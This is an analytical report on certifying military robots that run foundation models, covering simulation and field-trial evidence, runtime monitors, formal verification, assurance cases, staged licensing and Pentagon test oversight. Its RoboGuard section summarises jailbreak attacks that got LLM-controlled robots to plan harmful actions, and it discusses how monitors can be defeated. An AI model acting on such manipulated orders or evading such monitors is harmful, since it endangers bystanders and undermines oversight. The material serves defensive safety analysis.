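- *DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary world models invent successes when a real grasp would fail. Its own method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.
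- *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations with real trials on four tasks, but slightly inflated scores.
- *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that its simulated tasks were easier than the real ones, with only five real runs per task and model as a check.

The first two studies compared world models with conventional simulators, so their figures leave out any difference between those simulators and reality. Even a 2.8-percentage-point error is 28 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Computing shortcuts can make world models less accurate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some world models ranked two robot models in the wrong order when they generated each prediction in only two steps.

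Simulated testing is therefore good enough to help choose which versions to test live and to look for likely failures. It cannot yet replace live trials as evidence of a low failure rate. The simulation errors were also measured on tabletop tasks, and mud, smoke and crowds would be harder to simulate.

### Does retraining damage old skills?

A network that learns a new task can lose the ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when a robot model learned real-world tasks one after another by imitation. Mixing recordings of earlier tasks into the new training largely prevented it. The maker of the invented robot could do the same if it kept the old recordings and knew which skills to protect.

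The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when a large pretrained model learned by reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and receives rewards, and only a small set of its weights changed. Forgetting returned when any one of these three elements was removed. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did cause forgetting in models that answer questions about images. Those models did not control robots, so both results may be right, but the second is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning will prevent forgetting.

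Robot training can also damage a model's general abilities. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a model's score on a yes-or-no test of which objects were in a picture fell from 88.87 per cent to 0.04 per cent after training only on robot movements. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary image questions did not prevent the decline. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on this test, so the model that scored 0.04 per cent had probably stopped answering in the expected form, and may still have recognised the objects.

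Some lost skills can be recovered. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) swapped parts of a network between stages of training and found that the network kept useful knowledge of earlier tasks even when its performance on them had dropped. That would help the maker repair a faulty release, but it wouldn't help a platoon that received the release before anyone noticed the fault.

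Average scores are a poor way to notice that retraining has made a robot worse at one task. If a new release gains one point on each of 49 tasks and loses 49 points on the fiftieth, the average stays the same. Testers would have to repeat at least some trials of every approved task after each retraining, and more for tasks where a failure could injure someone.

### The University of Pennsylvania's field trials

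The publicly available evidence closest to military conditions comes from a University of Pennsylvania group with funding from the Army Research Laboratory. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) sent a small wheeled robot across rural ground at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and later through an office park in Philadelphia with a drone to help it. The sites had people, cars and ditches, and nobody cleared them for the trials.

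The robot has a language model on top of conventional software. In one mission, an operator reported hearing that a bridge was blocked and told the robot to check. The model, GPT-4o, listed possible obstacles, such as cars, debris and barriers, and set the object detector to look for them. It then chose actions from a fixed set, such as going to a point or mapping an area. A separate program rejected any action that was impossible on the current map and sent the reason back to the model. The robot drove to the bridge, found a traffic cone, a car and two people, and reported that the way was probably blocked.

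Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field*, combine these missions with three earlier ones.

| Order | Completed | Distance | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for activity near the red houses | 1 of 3 | 1,200 m | Lost its position once, lost its radio link once |
| Inspect the black vehicle at the end of the driveway | 2 of 2 | 231 m | Nothing reported |
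| Check whether the bridge is blocked | 4 of 4 | 265 m | Nothing reported |
| Look for activity near the gate | 1 of 1 | 132 m | Nothing reported |
| Find the parking lot east of the bridge | 1 of 1 | 450 m | Nothing reported |
| Three other orders | 3 of 3 | 164 to 303 m | Missed obstacles on two, and a person took over briefly |

The planner handled vague and even mistaken orders well. When the order gave the wrong location for a black vehicle, which was actually at the beginning of the driveway, the robot noticed the mistake and found the vehicle both times. *SPINE* (2024), an earlier paper by the group, reported that missions averaged 1,126 seconds with one open-ended order and 1,035 seconds with five explicit instructions. A platoon leader under fire might accept a mission that takes 9 per cent longer in return for sending four fewer messages.

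Twelve of the 14 missions succeeded, including the two in which a person took over. Under Figure's rule that any safety intervention is a failure, the robot completed at most ten, or 71 per cent. With so few missions, even twelve successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 57 and 98 per cent.

The robot completed all 11 missions of up to 450 metres, some with help, but only one of three at 1,200 metres. In one failure, wind blew leaves around the laser scanner, and the robot permanently lost track of its position. In the other, it lost the radio link to the server that ran the language model. Testers who ran only short missions could have missed both problems, and the invented robot's ordinary supply run is two kilometres.

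In another set of trials, the ground robot's success depended heavily on having a map. The operator told the robots to assess a chemical spill about 100 metres away. The ground robot failed all three attempts without a map. It succeeded in all three attempts with a map made from satellite images, and in five of six with a map that the drone built during the mission. The robot and the order were the same each time, so a certificate based on trials in mapped areas would mean little for a town whose layout shelling had changed.

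In two longer demonstrations in the office park, the ground robot drove itself 90 and 93 per cent of the time, and the operator gave it about 20 updates in each. A safety operator took over when it met buses, potholes, puddles or kerbs that it could not handle. While searching for people, it correctly identified five, reported one who was not there and missed one who was in its camera's view. In the platoon's search of the school, missing a person could be fatal. The drone's detector was also unreliable, and in one demonstration 127 of its 708 detections were false.

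Relying on a radio link is a serious weakness in war, so the group also trained a small language model to run on the drone itself. The small model wrote a correct plan for eight of 11 orders, compared with all 11 for GPT-4o. In flight, the drone carried out three of four orders at the first attempt. In the other, it confused the northern parking lot with the southern one. Separately, a small vision model's output described blood on a person's clothes but then classed the person as uninjured, while a model ten times larger gave the correct answer.

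A follow-up paper, *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025), reports that teams of two to four robots succeeded in 14 of 16 real missions. In one failure, a robot could not finish its part, but the language model misinterpreted the robot's report and marked the mission as a success. The checking program had blocked every physically impossible action but could not check whether the plan still served the mission's purpose.

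These trials used language models that are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer planning mistakes. A model small enough to run on a robot may also be much better now than the one the group used. But the sensors and mapping software failed on leaves, kerbs and puddles, and a better language model would not by itself fix those failures. The group said in 2025 that it knew of no accepted way to evaluate such missions, so another team could not easily repeat them with newer software and compare results.

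### What nobody has published

None of these studies involved a weapon, a jammer or an enemy using camouflage, decoys or painted signs to deceive the robot. The Pennsylvania robot lost its link by accident, but an enemy would cut it when the loss would do the most harm. Armed forces and companies may have tested robots against such measures, but they have not published figures usable by outsiders. People can also get robot models to accept unsafe orders, although makers report that this is much harder with newer models.

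Rare failures are just as poorly documented. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs of a single task without a failure, but even the largest real-robot studies here spread their runs over several models, tasks or homes. Most of the robots in these studies fail so often that measuring rare failures is not yet urgent, but it will be once a maker offers a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

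### Which evidence carries over?

The main argument for applying test evidence from one place or task to another is that robots' abilities can carry over. Helix 2.5 did familiar chores in homes it had never entered, π0.7 folded a shirt with arms that had never done so, and in Toyota's blind trials, practice on many tasks helped with new ones. Changes in lighting and background did little harm to performance in the simulated tests. If the hypothetical robot delivers water reliably around one village, testers have good reason to expect that it can do so around another with similar roads.

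The evidence against reusing earlier test results concerns how often a robot fails. ABot-M0's failure rate rose sixfold under changed conditions, and the Pennsylvania robot did much worse over longer distances and without a map. Moving a camera is one of the most damaging changes, so the small robot's results may not hold for the truck-sized vehicle, whose cameras sit higher. Retraining can also undo a skill that testers have already checked. Testers could therefore use earlier results to decide what to try next and how many trials to plan, but they would need new trials in the new village before quantifying the risk.

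## Can runtime limits and staged approval make up for what testing cannot cover?

Nobody can rerun the trials in every village a platoon might enter. Engineers can instead restrict what the hypothetical robot can do while it works, and officials can approve it for a few jobs at first and add others as evidence accumulates. Both approaches are meant to limit the damage when the foundation model is wrong, on the assumption that it sometimes will be.

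### A monitor that can take over

In runtime assurance, a simple, separately verified monitor overrides an unverified controller just before it breaks a limit. The usual design, called Simplex, has four parts, which Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend for machines that use foundation models:

1. The controller, here the foundation model, proposes each movement.
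2. The monitor measures a few quantities, such as speed and the distance to the nearest object.
3. The switching rule specifies the measurements at which the controller loses control.
4. The fallback, such as an emergency brake, then takes over. It can be crude, but engineers must have verified it.

Suppose the robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second. The brakes engage 0.2 seconds after the monitor takes its measurement, and then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. The robot needs this much room to stop:

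d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres

The monitor must therefore act while the robot is at least 1.4 metres from the wall. If it acts only at one metre, the robot will hit the wall at about 1.3 metres per second.

In practice, the monitor has to brake earlier. If it measures only ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between measurements, and a laser scanner error of 0.1 metres brings the total braking distance to 1.7 metres. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers almost two metres before the robot stops, so the monitor would have to brake when the person is almost 3.7 metres away. On a village street the robot would brake constantly, so the monitor could cap its speed instead. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs only 0.6 metres to stop before a wall, not counting the margins for measurement delay and scanner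 error.

The calculation is reliable only if the braking figure is right for the surface. In wet mud the same brakes might slow the robot half as quickly, so it would need 2.4 metres to stop. A monitor set for dry ground would trigger the brakes 1.4 metres from the wall, as designed, and the robot would still hit the wall at 1.4 metres per second. Engineers have to use the braking figure for the worst surface the robot may cross, or give the monitor a way to measure grip.

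Testers can examine such a monitor much more easily than the model. They can drive the robot at obstacles, and 2,995 staged approaches without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. At one approach a minute, that takes about 50 hours. Most of this evidence still applies after the model is retrained, because new weights do not change the monitor or the brakes. It stops applying if the new model drives the robot into situations the staged approaches did not cover, such as a sharp turn on a slope. Similar independent limits, along with a safety pilot, let engineers fly frequently changing software in the X-62A.

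The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook calls runtime assurance a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy and presents it largely as a way to make tests safer. It also warns that finding the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge when many quantities matter at once. The runtime monitor needs its own verification and uses some of the robot's computing power.

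The fallback can be harder to design than the monitor. Stopping is safe in front of a pedestrian but not on a road under artillery fire, and a robot carrying a casualty may do more harm by waiting than by going on. An enemy who learns that the robot stops for obstacles can also halt a supply run by putting a cardboard box in the road. A gun has a simpler fallback, which is not to fire. That protects bystanders but may leave a platoon without support when it needs it.

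A monitor that works well can also hide a bad model. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes a fault in the equipment that broadcasts a Boeing 787's position. The software detected and corrected misaligned data, but nobody tracked the errors, so the developers did not know how often they occurred or how long each recovery took. Testers of the invented robot should likewise count emergency stops. If the robot finishes 100 runs without touching anyone, but only because the monitor braked 4,000 times, its model keeps steering towards people.

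### Which of the directive's demands can a monitor enforce?

A monitor can enforce a limit if simple sensors can detect when the robot is about to break it. The table sorts several requirements of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 by whether they meet this condition.

| Demand | What the monitor could measure | Can it enforce the demand? |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the attack within a set time | Elapsed time | Yes |
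| Stay within a set area | Satellite position, or motion sensors under jamming | Yes, within the error of the position |
| Keep to other limits, such as a top speed | Speed of the tracks | Yes, apart from slipping |
| Break off or ask the operator when a limit cannot be met | The same quantities, and the state of the radio | Yes, for the limits above |
| Attack only targets that an operator has selected | Whether the operator has confirmed, and where the gun points | Partly |
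| Take account of the risk to bystanders | Warm bodies near the line of fire | Partly |
| Function as anticipated when given an order | Nothing that shows what the order meant | No |
| Comply with the law of war | Nothing that shows who is a lawful target | No |

Even the easier limits need some care. If the enemy jams the satellite signal and the robot's own position estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance travelled, the estimate could be off by 20 metres after two kilometres. The monitor would then have to stop the robot 20 metres inside the boundary.

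A weapon lock can enforce only the part of a requirement that it can measure. Suppose a sergeant confirms a man 100 metres away as a target, and the lock then permits fire only within one degree of that direction, which is about 1.75 metres to either side at that range. A man walking across the line of fire at 1.5 metres per second leaves this area in about 1.2 seconds, and somebody else may enter it. The lock can guarantee that the sergeant confirmed a target and that the gun still points within one degree of that direction, but not that the same man is standing there.

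To check that the target is a fighter, the monitor would have to interpret the picture, the same task the model does unreliably. A second recognition program helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the model picks the wrong person in 1 encounter out of 100, and the second program misses 1 in 100 of those errors. If their errors are unrelated, a wrong choice gets past both in 1 encounter out of 10,000. But if developers trained both on similar photographs and both confuse crutches with rifles, the second program might miss half of the model's errors, and a wrong choice would get past both in 1 encounter out of 200.

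Engineers can sometimes replace a judgment about what a robot is seeing with a measurement. A heat sensor cannot identify a civilian, but a monitor could use one to block the trigger whenever a second warm body is within two metres of the line of fire. This rule would protect many bystanders, but it would also stop the gun from firing in most crowded places, and enemies could exploit it by sheltering beside civilians. A monitor can prevent only the harms that someone has expressed as measurable limits, so the autonomy guidebook overstates the case by crediting runtime assurance with "preventing unintended harmful actions" in general.

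### RoboGuard and other checks on meaning

Several research groups are trying to build monitors that judge whether an action makes sense in context. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a collision a failure of "action safety" and putting a soft toy on a hot stove a failure of "decision safety". A collision filter has no information about why the toy should not go there. A language model that reviews plans may catch the mistake, but it can be wrong or be manipulated, and it cannot guarantee that the arm stops in time. Kim and colleagues therefore call for one gate that screens plans and another that screens movements.

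Kim and colleagues reject relying only on training the robot's own model to be safe, because nothing would then stop a wrong decision from reaching the motors. They also doubt that a single learned guardrail could cover everything, because real recordings contain very few catastrophes and the guardrail would have the fewest examples of the failures that matter most. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, likewise call for layered guardrails that take account of context. Kim and colleagues' position paper reports no trials of the full arrangement.

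RoboGuard is a tested example of a gate for plans. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built it for a wheeled robot whose language model chooses actions from a fixed menu (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). Before a mission, an engineer gives RoboGuard a few general rules, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. During the mission, a second language model uses the robot's current map to turn these rules into precise ones for that place. This second model never receives the user's orders, so a malicious user cannot manipulate it directly.

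RoboGuard writes the precise rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. For the invented robot, one might be

G ¬goto(room_3)

where G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". Conventional software joins all the rules into one formula and steps through the proposed plan to see whether it breaks any of them. If it does, the robot gets a plan that satisfies the rules instead. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the plan coming out of this stage always satisfies the formula, whatever the robot's own model proposed. The proof does not cover whether the second model wrote the right rules.

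The experiments used seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon and colliding with a person. Each kind had ten wordings, and the team ran each wording in three simulated environments, for 210 runs per attack method. The table gives the share of harmful plans that went through.

| How the attacker asked | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
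| A request inside a standard deceptive text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| A deceptive text written by an attack program | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same program, with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

All the harmless tasks still succeeded. On the real robot, the attack program succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it, although with only 35 attempts, its true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8 per cent.

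This is a large improvement against deliberate attacks, and it did not reduce the robot's performance on the harmless tasks. But 2.3 per cent is still 23 times a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the experiments did not measure how often RoboGuard catches mistakes the robot makes with ordinary orders. The remaining failures occurred because the second model sometimes missed a rule, for instance when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

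To work on the platoon's robot, RoboGuard would need an accurate map and a plan made of named actions. If the map omits the people in the back room because the robot overlooked them, no rule will protect them. A vision-language-action model that turns pictures directly into joint movements produces no plan of named actions, so this type of checker would have nothing to check. Even general rules are difficult to choose for the armed version, because "do not harm anyone" would disable the gun and "harm only lawful targets" requires judgment that the monitor lacks.

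DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped to pay for RoboGuard through a small programme on this problem. In its call for proposals, *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, which closed in January 2025, DARPA asked how far anyone can assure that such robots will "behave only as directed and intended". It wanted assurances with clear assumptions, and would also accept proofs that some assurance is impossible. Each study gets between $100,000 and $300,000 for at most 12 months, roughly enough to pay one researcher for a year.

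DARPA's web page still lists SAFRON as within its period of performance and gives no results. RoboGuard is a useful product of the programme, but studies of this size are meant to explore ideas, and a test agency should not expect them to produce a certification method.

### Formal verification and the October 2026 agenda

Mathematical proof works well for small programs. If a trigger lock has five on/off inputs, a computer can check all 32 combinations and prove that the trigger never moves without a confirmation.

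Proofs about neural networks start from a range of inputs instead of a single one. A verifier might let every pixel of a picture vary by 1 per cent, then calculate the range of values each neuron could take, through to the output. If these ranges show that "person" always stays the top answer, the proof covers every picture in the input range, including those nobody tested.

The ranges a verifier computes tend to become too wide to be useful. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. This imprecision builds up from layer to layer. Splitting the problem into cases restores precision. Many neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, so each neuron whose input could have either sign creates two cases. With 100 such neurons, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, which is more than 10³⁰.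 Good tools avoid most of them. Zheng and colleagues report successes with perception networks and with a learned emergency braking system, which researchers verified together with a model of the vehicle. But DARPA states in its SAFRON call that current verifiers do not scale to large foundation models.

Faster computers would not supply the missing specification, because no formula over pixels describes every picture of a man on crutches. Engineers can prove that small changes to one such picture leave the model's output unchanged, but that proof does not cover a picture of another man in different light.

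In their October 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose to get round this by leaving the foundation model unverified and building the robot so that the model's output has to pass through parts that engineers can check. The model would turn camera images into a "symbolic world model", an explicit list of objects, their positions and how they relate to each other. Conventional software would reason over the list and plan from it, and a Simplex monitor would guard the robot's movements.

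Each part would have a contract stating its assumptions and guarantees. The detector might be required to locate people to within 0.3 metres at distances up to 30 metres, provided the lens is clean and there is enough light. If those conditions fail, the detector would have to report "unknown" instead of a guess. If the maker retrains the detector and the new version meets the same contract, engineers do not need to verify the rest of the robot again. However, the evidence that a learned detector meets its contract still comes from tests.

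Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the agenda's main weakness, an "assurance gap" between the physical world and the symbols, and have no complete solution to it. If the model leaves a pedestrian off the list, every later step can be logically correct and the robot can still run the pedestrian over. They suggest starting with tasks where software can check the answer, then combining verified parts, then certifying whole machines that have monitors, and only then attempting direct proofs about foundation models. They regard proofs about unrestricted general-purpose behaviour as a distant challenge that should not hold up safer designs.

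This approach makes the robot less general. The platoon could request only tasks that the list of objects and the planner can express, and the maker could not use a single network that turns images directly into movements. Those limits would probably be acceptable for a robot that hauls loads, but one that must tell whether a frightened man is about to surrender would need categories that are much harder to define.

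### Assurance cases

A monitor's test results, a proof about a trigger lock and a few hundred supply runs are different kinds of evidence, and officials need some way to combine them. An assurance case does this by starting from a claim, such as "The robot is acceptably safe for carrying supplies on farm tracks by day", and breaking it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. One branch might read:

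- The robot does not injure people on the track.
  - The monitor detects anyone within six metres. (Evidence: staged approaches in rain, dust and low sun.)
  - The brakes stop the robot in the distance that the monitor assumes. (Evidence: measurements with a full load in mud.)
  - Soldiers do not switch the monitor off. (Evidence: logs from a month with an ordinary platoon.)

The autonomy guidebook recommends that authors also list and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. For the brakes, one defeater is that the tracks wear down after three months at the front.

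UL, an American safety organisation, first published UL 4600, a standard for products such as driverless cars, in 2020. It requires a safety case for the whole product and lists the topics the case must address, but it leaves the choice of tests and most pass marks to the developer. It also calls for measurements in service that would reveal false claims in the safety case. The maker of the invented robot would need evidence about the robot's hardware, software, maintenance and users. An army that adopted the standard could then approve one robot for one set of conditions, with a record of every assumption behind the decision. UL 4600 contains no method for judging whether an attack is lawful, so it would be much more useful for the hauler than for the armed version.

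AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is used to build a safety case for a machine's learned component. Its users derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole machine. They then justify the training data, how they trained the model, how they tested it on separate data and how they installed it. For a person detector, they might have to show that the data include people lying down, in camouflage and on crutches. A successful safety case would let the platoon rely on that detector in the setting the case specifies. But if one network does everything from seeing to steering, the component is nearly the whole robot, and its requirements are as hard to write as the robot's own.

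A well-built argument can rest on poor evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although its maker had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people responsible had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had not done the search for hazards that the document was supposed to record.

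Weak spots are also easy to miss in a long argument. If a claim depends on 20 smaller claims, and officials are 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all 20 are true is only about 36 per cent if their errors are unrelated. The autonomy guidebook says overall confidence is difficult to assess, especially where judgment is involved, and Zheng and colleagues advise against merging proofs, statistics and field reports into a single score. An official may therefore face a document of several hundred pages with no agreed way to tell how strong its argument is.

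Reviewers can reduce this danger. Someone other than the maker should look for defeaters, or reasons the case might be wrong, and have the authority to reject it. Every claim about a failure rate should give the number of trials behind it, so that "the robot reliably detects people" becomes "the robot detected 290 of 300 people". An assurance case makes gaps in the evidence easier to find, but it adds no evidence. An official who would not accept 30 supply runs as enough evidence in a test report should not accept them in an assurance case.

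### Licensing the robot in stages

Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed in 2016 that authorities license autonomous systems much as they license drivers. A licence would permit certain missions in certain surroundings under a stated way of operating. Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights and has trouble with strong winds and tall obstacles. It might first be licensed for light winds over flat ground, then for strong winds or obstacles but not both, and finally for general use.

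The words "not both" matter because conditions can interact, as load and mud do on the supply run. A series of licences for the invented robot might look like this.

| Permitted use | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Carrying supplies on mapped farm tracks by day | Monitor and brake tests, and about 3,000 clean runs to rule out 1 serious failure in 1,000 |
| The same job at night or in villages, but not both | New runs in each condition |
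| The same job in villages at night | Runs that combine the two |
| Searching buildings, with soldiers treating "empty" as unconfirmed | Searches with hidden people, and proof that tired soldiers obey the restriction |
| Firing at targets that an operator confirms on a screen | A verified lock, the directive's weapon tests and a legal review |
| Clearing buildings by itself | Both senior reviews, and evidence that it can tell fighters from civilians |

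Tate and colleagues would accept several kinds of evidence, including proofs, test results, earlier licences and the system's record in similar conditions. They also want a "normative oracle", which consists of an answer key, a way to grade behaviour against it and a score. The key doesn't have to contain the ideal action. It is easy to recognise that a robot has got stuck on rough ground, for example, even when it is difficult to choose a good path. This kind of grading could cover much of the hauling work, but it would help less with a search in which the robot must decide whether to break down a door.

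Licensing would continue after fielding. The platoon's ordinary deliveries would count as evidence for a wider licence, and every upgrade would need new tests. If those tests led to a narrower licence, the army could restore the old software. In 2025 the autonomy guidebook adopted a similar idea, "task-based certification", which would withhold certification for tasks where the system has not proved trustworthy. The guidebook also says that grading complex decisions can be subjective.

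In the 2016 proposal, Tate and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had no established way to combine evidence into a level of confidence, and they judged existing methods insufficient for fielding systems that learn. A robot that changes only when its maker retrains it is easier to evaluate than one that learns on the job, because each version stays the same while testers examine it. But a robot with four releases a year would still need four rounds of licensing.

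Licences work best when a monitor can enforce their terms. "Farm tracks by day" can become an area on a map, a range of hours and a top speed, and the monitor can keep the robot within those limits even if the lieutenant orders otherwise. "Supplies only" is harder to enforce because a monitor cannot detect what is in a crate. Officials should therefore write as much of a licence as they can in measurable terms and treat the rest as orders to soldiers. Operational testers then have to check whether soldiers follow those orders.

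### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to medical software in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the product, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release changes that stay within it without applying again. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

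A plan for the invented robot could let the maker release retrained models for three approved delivery jobs, as long as the monitor, the brakes and the list of jobs stay the same. Each release would have to complete 299 runs of every job without a serious failure, which rules out failure rates above 1 in 100. Ten robots doing 20 runs a day each would finish these 897 runs in four and a half days. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 would take the same robots 45 days, about half the time between releases. Officials would have to decide which standard to apply to each job. Under Directive 3000.09, an armed robot could have such a plan if the approval is worded to include it, but each release would still need appropriate retesting.

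The maker could defeat the plan by submitting models repeatedly. A model that fails seriously once in 100 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 runs of one job without a serious failure. If the maker submits ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The plan would have to limit the number of attempts and require the maker to report the failed ones. Testers would also have to withhold some scenes from the maker and use fresh ones for later releases.

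The FDA's method also depends on developers describing changes before they make them. A developer can plan to make a scan reader more accurate on images from a new type of scanner. But retraining a general-purpose model may give it abilities that nobody planned. A robot that could only carry water might be able to open doors after retraining. The maker could still release the retrained model under the plan for hauling water, but only if something outside the model keeps the robot on the approved track and out of the houses.

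## Does the Pentagon apply its own rules, and has it the means to?

A change plan still needs people to check each retrained model against it, reject the ones that fall outside it, and visit the platoon months later to see how soldiers use the robot. The Pentagon has rules for much of this work, but outsiders can't easily tell whether officials follow them because the department does not discuss individual reviews. Since May 2025, the department has also had far fewer people to check test results independently.

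### The record of senior reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had yet required senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* cites the statement and contrasts it with officials' answers since the 2023 revision.

A count of zero could mean that the services had not proposed any weapon that selects its own targets. It could also mean that they had proposed several, but that these fell under the exemptions or that the services classed them as semi-autonomous because they intended to use them that way. The services could class the armed version of the hypothetical robot as semi-autonomous for the same reason, and it would then never appear in a count of senior reviews. The 2019 statement therefore does not show whether the directive restrained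 anyone.

In 2023 officials stopped giving even a count. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon, and gave no reason. Michael Horowitz, whose office was responsible for the policy, confirmed only that there were "lots of conversations" about different systems. In August a senior Pentagon expert said that the department had started the process and was putting the new text's rigour into practice, but that the details were "not unclassified". This probably means that officials had begun to examine at least one weapon, although the expert could have meant only that the new working group was meeting.

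Little has become public since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior officials had not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. That June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about reviews.

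The department has good reasons to keep some details secret. If an enemy learned that officials had approved a weapon only for open desert, it would fight that weapon in towns. But the department could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, approved, rejected and exempted by waiver without revealing any weapon's limits, and in 2019 it disclosed one of those numbers. Without these counts, outsiders can't distinguish a strict process from a formality. Ten approvals out of ten applications would suggest a very different process from ten out of forty, though even the second ratio would be hard to interpret if the services had withdrawn their weakest proposals beforehand.

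The Congressional Research Service notes that a law passed for the 2025 budget year requires the Pentagon to report annually to the congressional defence committees, until the end of 2029, on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports could let the committees compare the evidence that different weapons needed for approval. A robot maker without access to the reports would have to ask the working group what evidence it expects, and could not check the answer against earlier decisions.

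### The cut to the test office

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent operational test office, on 27 May 2025. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The order reduced it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a cut of about half.

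A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) reports a larger cut, from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, citing a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The two figures are compatible if about a third of the civilian posts were already vacant.

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Staff pay can account for only a small part of that, since the 48 people removed would each have had to cost over $6 million a year to explain it all. Much of the rest would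 presumably come from cutting contractors, whose analysts did much of the office's technical work.

There is a case for the cut. The services' own test agencies run the trials, so a second layer of review can cause delay and duplication, and GAO itself found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But each agency belongs to the service that wants the weapon, and Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to provide a judgment from outside. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from POGO, a group that investigates government waste and misconduct, describes the failures that led to DOT&E's creation, including an Army anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York and rifles that malfunctioned in combat.

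Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires. The annual report to Congress alone ran to 498 pages for 2024, according to CBS News. Behler also expected the loss of contractor support to weaken oversight. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable applies here too, because officials are more likely to accept a robot maker's figures if nobody independent has time to examine them.

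### Has testing become worse since the cut?

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) reported that the changes had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) names electronic warfare as one gap in expertise. That would matter for the invented robot, because someone has to judge whether its trials under radio jamming were realistic.

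The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, but accounts differ. Senator Warren's letter gives a drop from 265 to 173. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number in May 2025, before Hegseth's order, with 90 removed afterwards, and POGO counts 99 removals. The load rose by about a third on Warren's figures, from 2.8 to 3.8 programmes per member of staff, but stayed at about 1.8 on Breaking Defense's. GAO's finding that staff had too much work fits Warren's figures better, although the loss of contractors could have overloaded them in either case.

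According to Breaking Defense, employees told GAO that some programmes were removed because they had been cancelled or merged, and others because the office had decided it no longer needed to oversee them. POGO's example of a programme that lost the office's oversight is the Army's new rifle, which the Army can still test itself.

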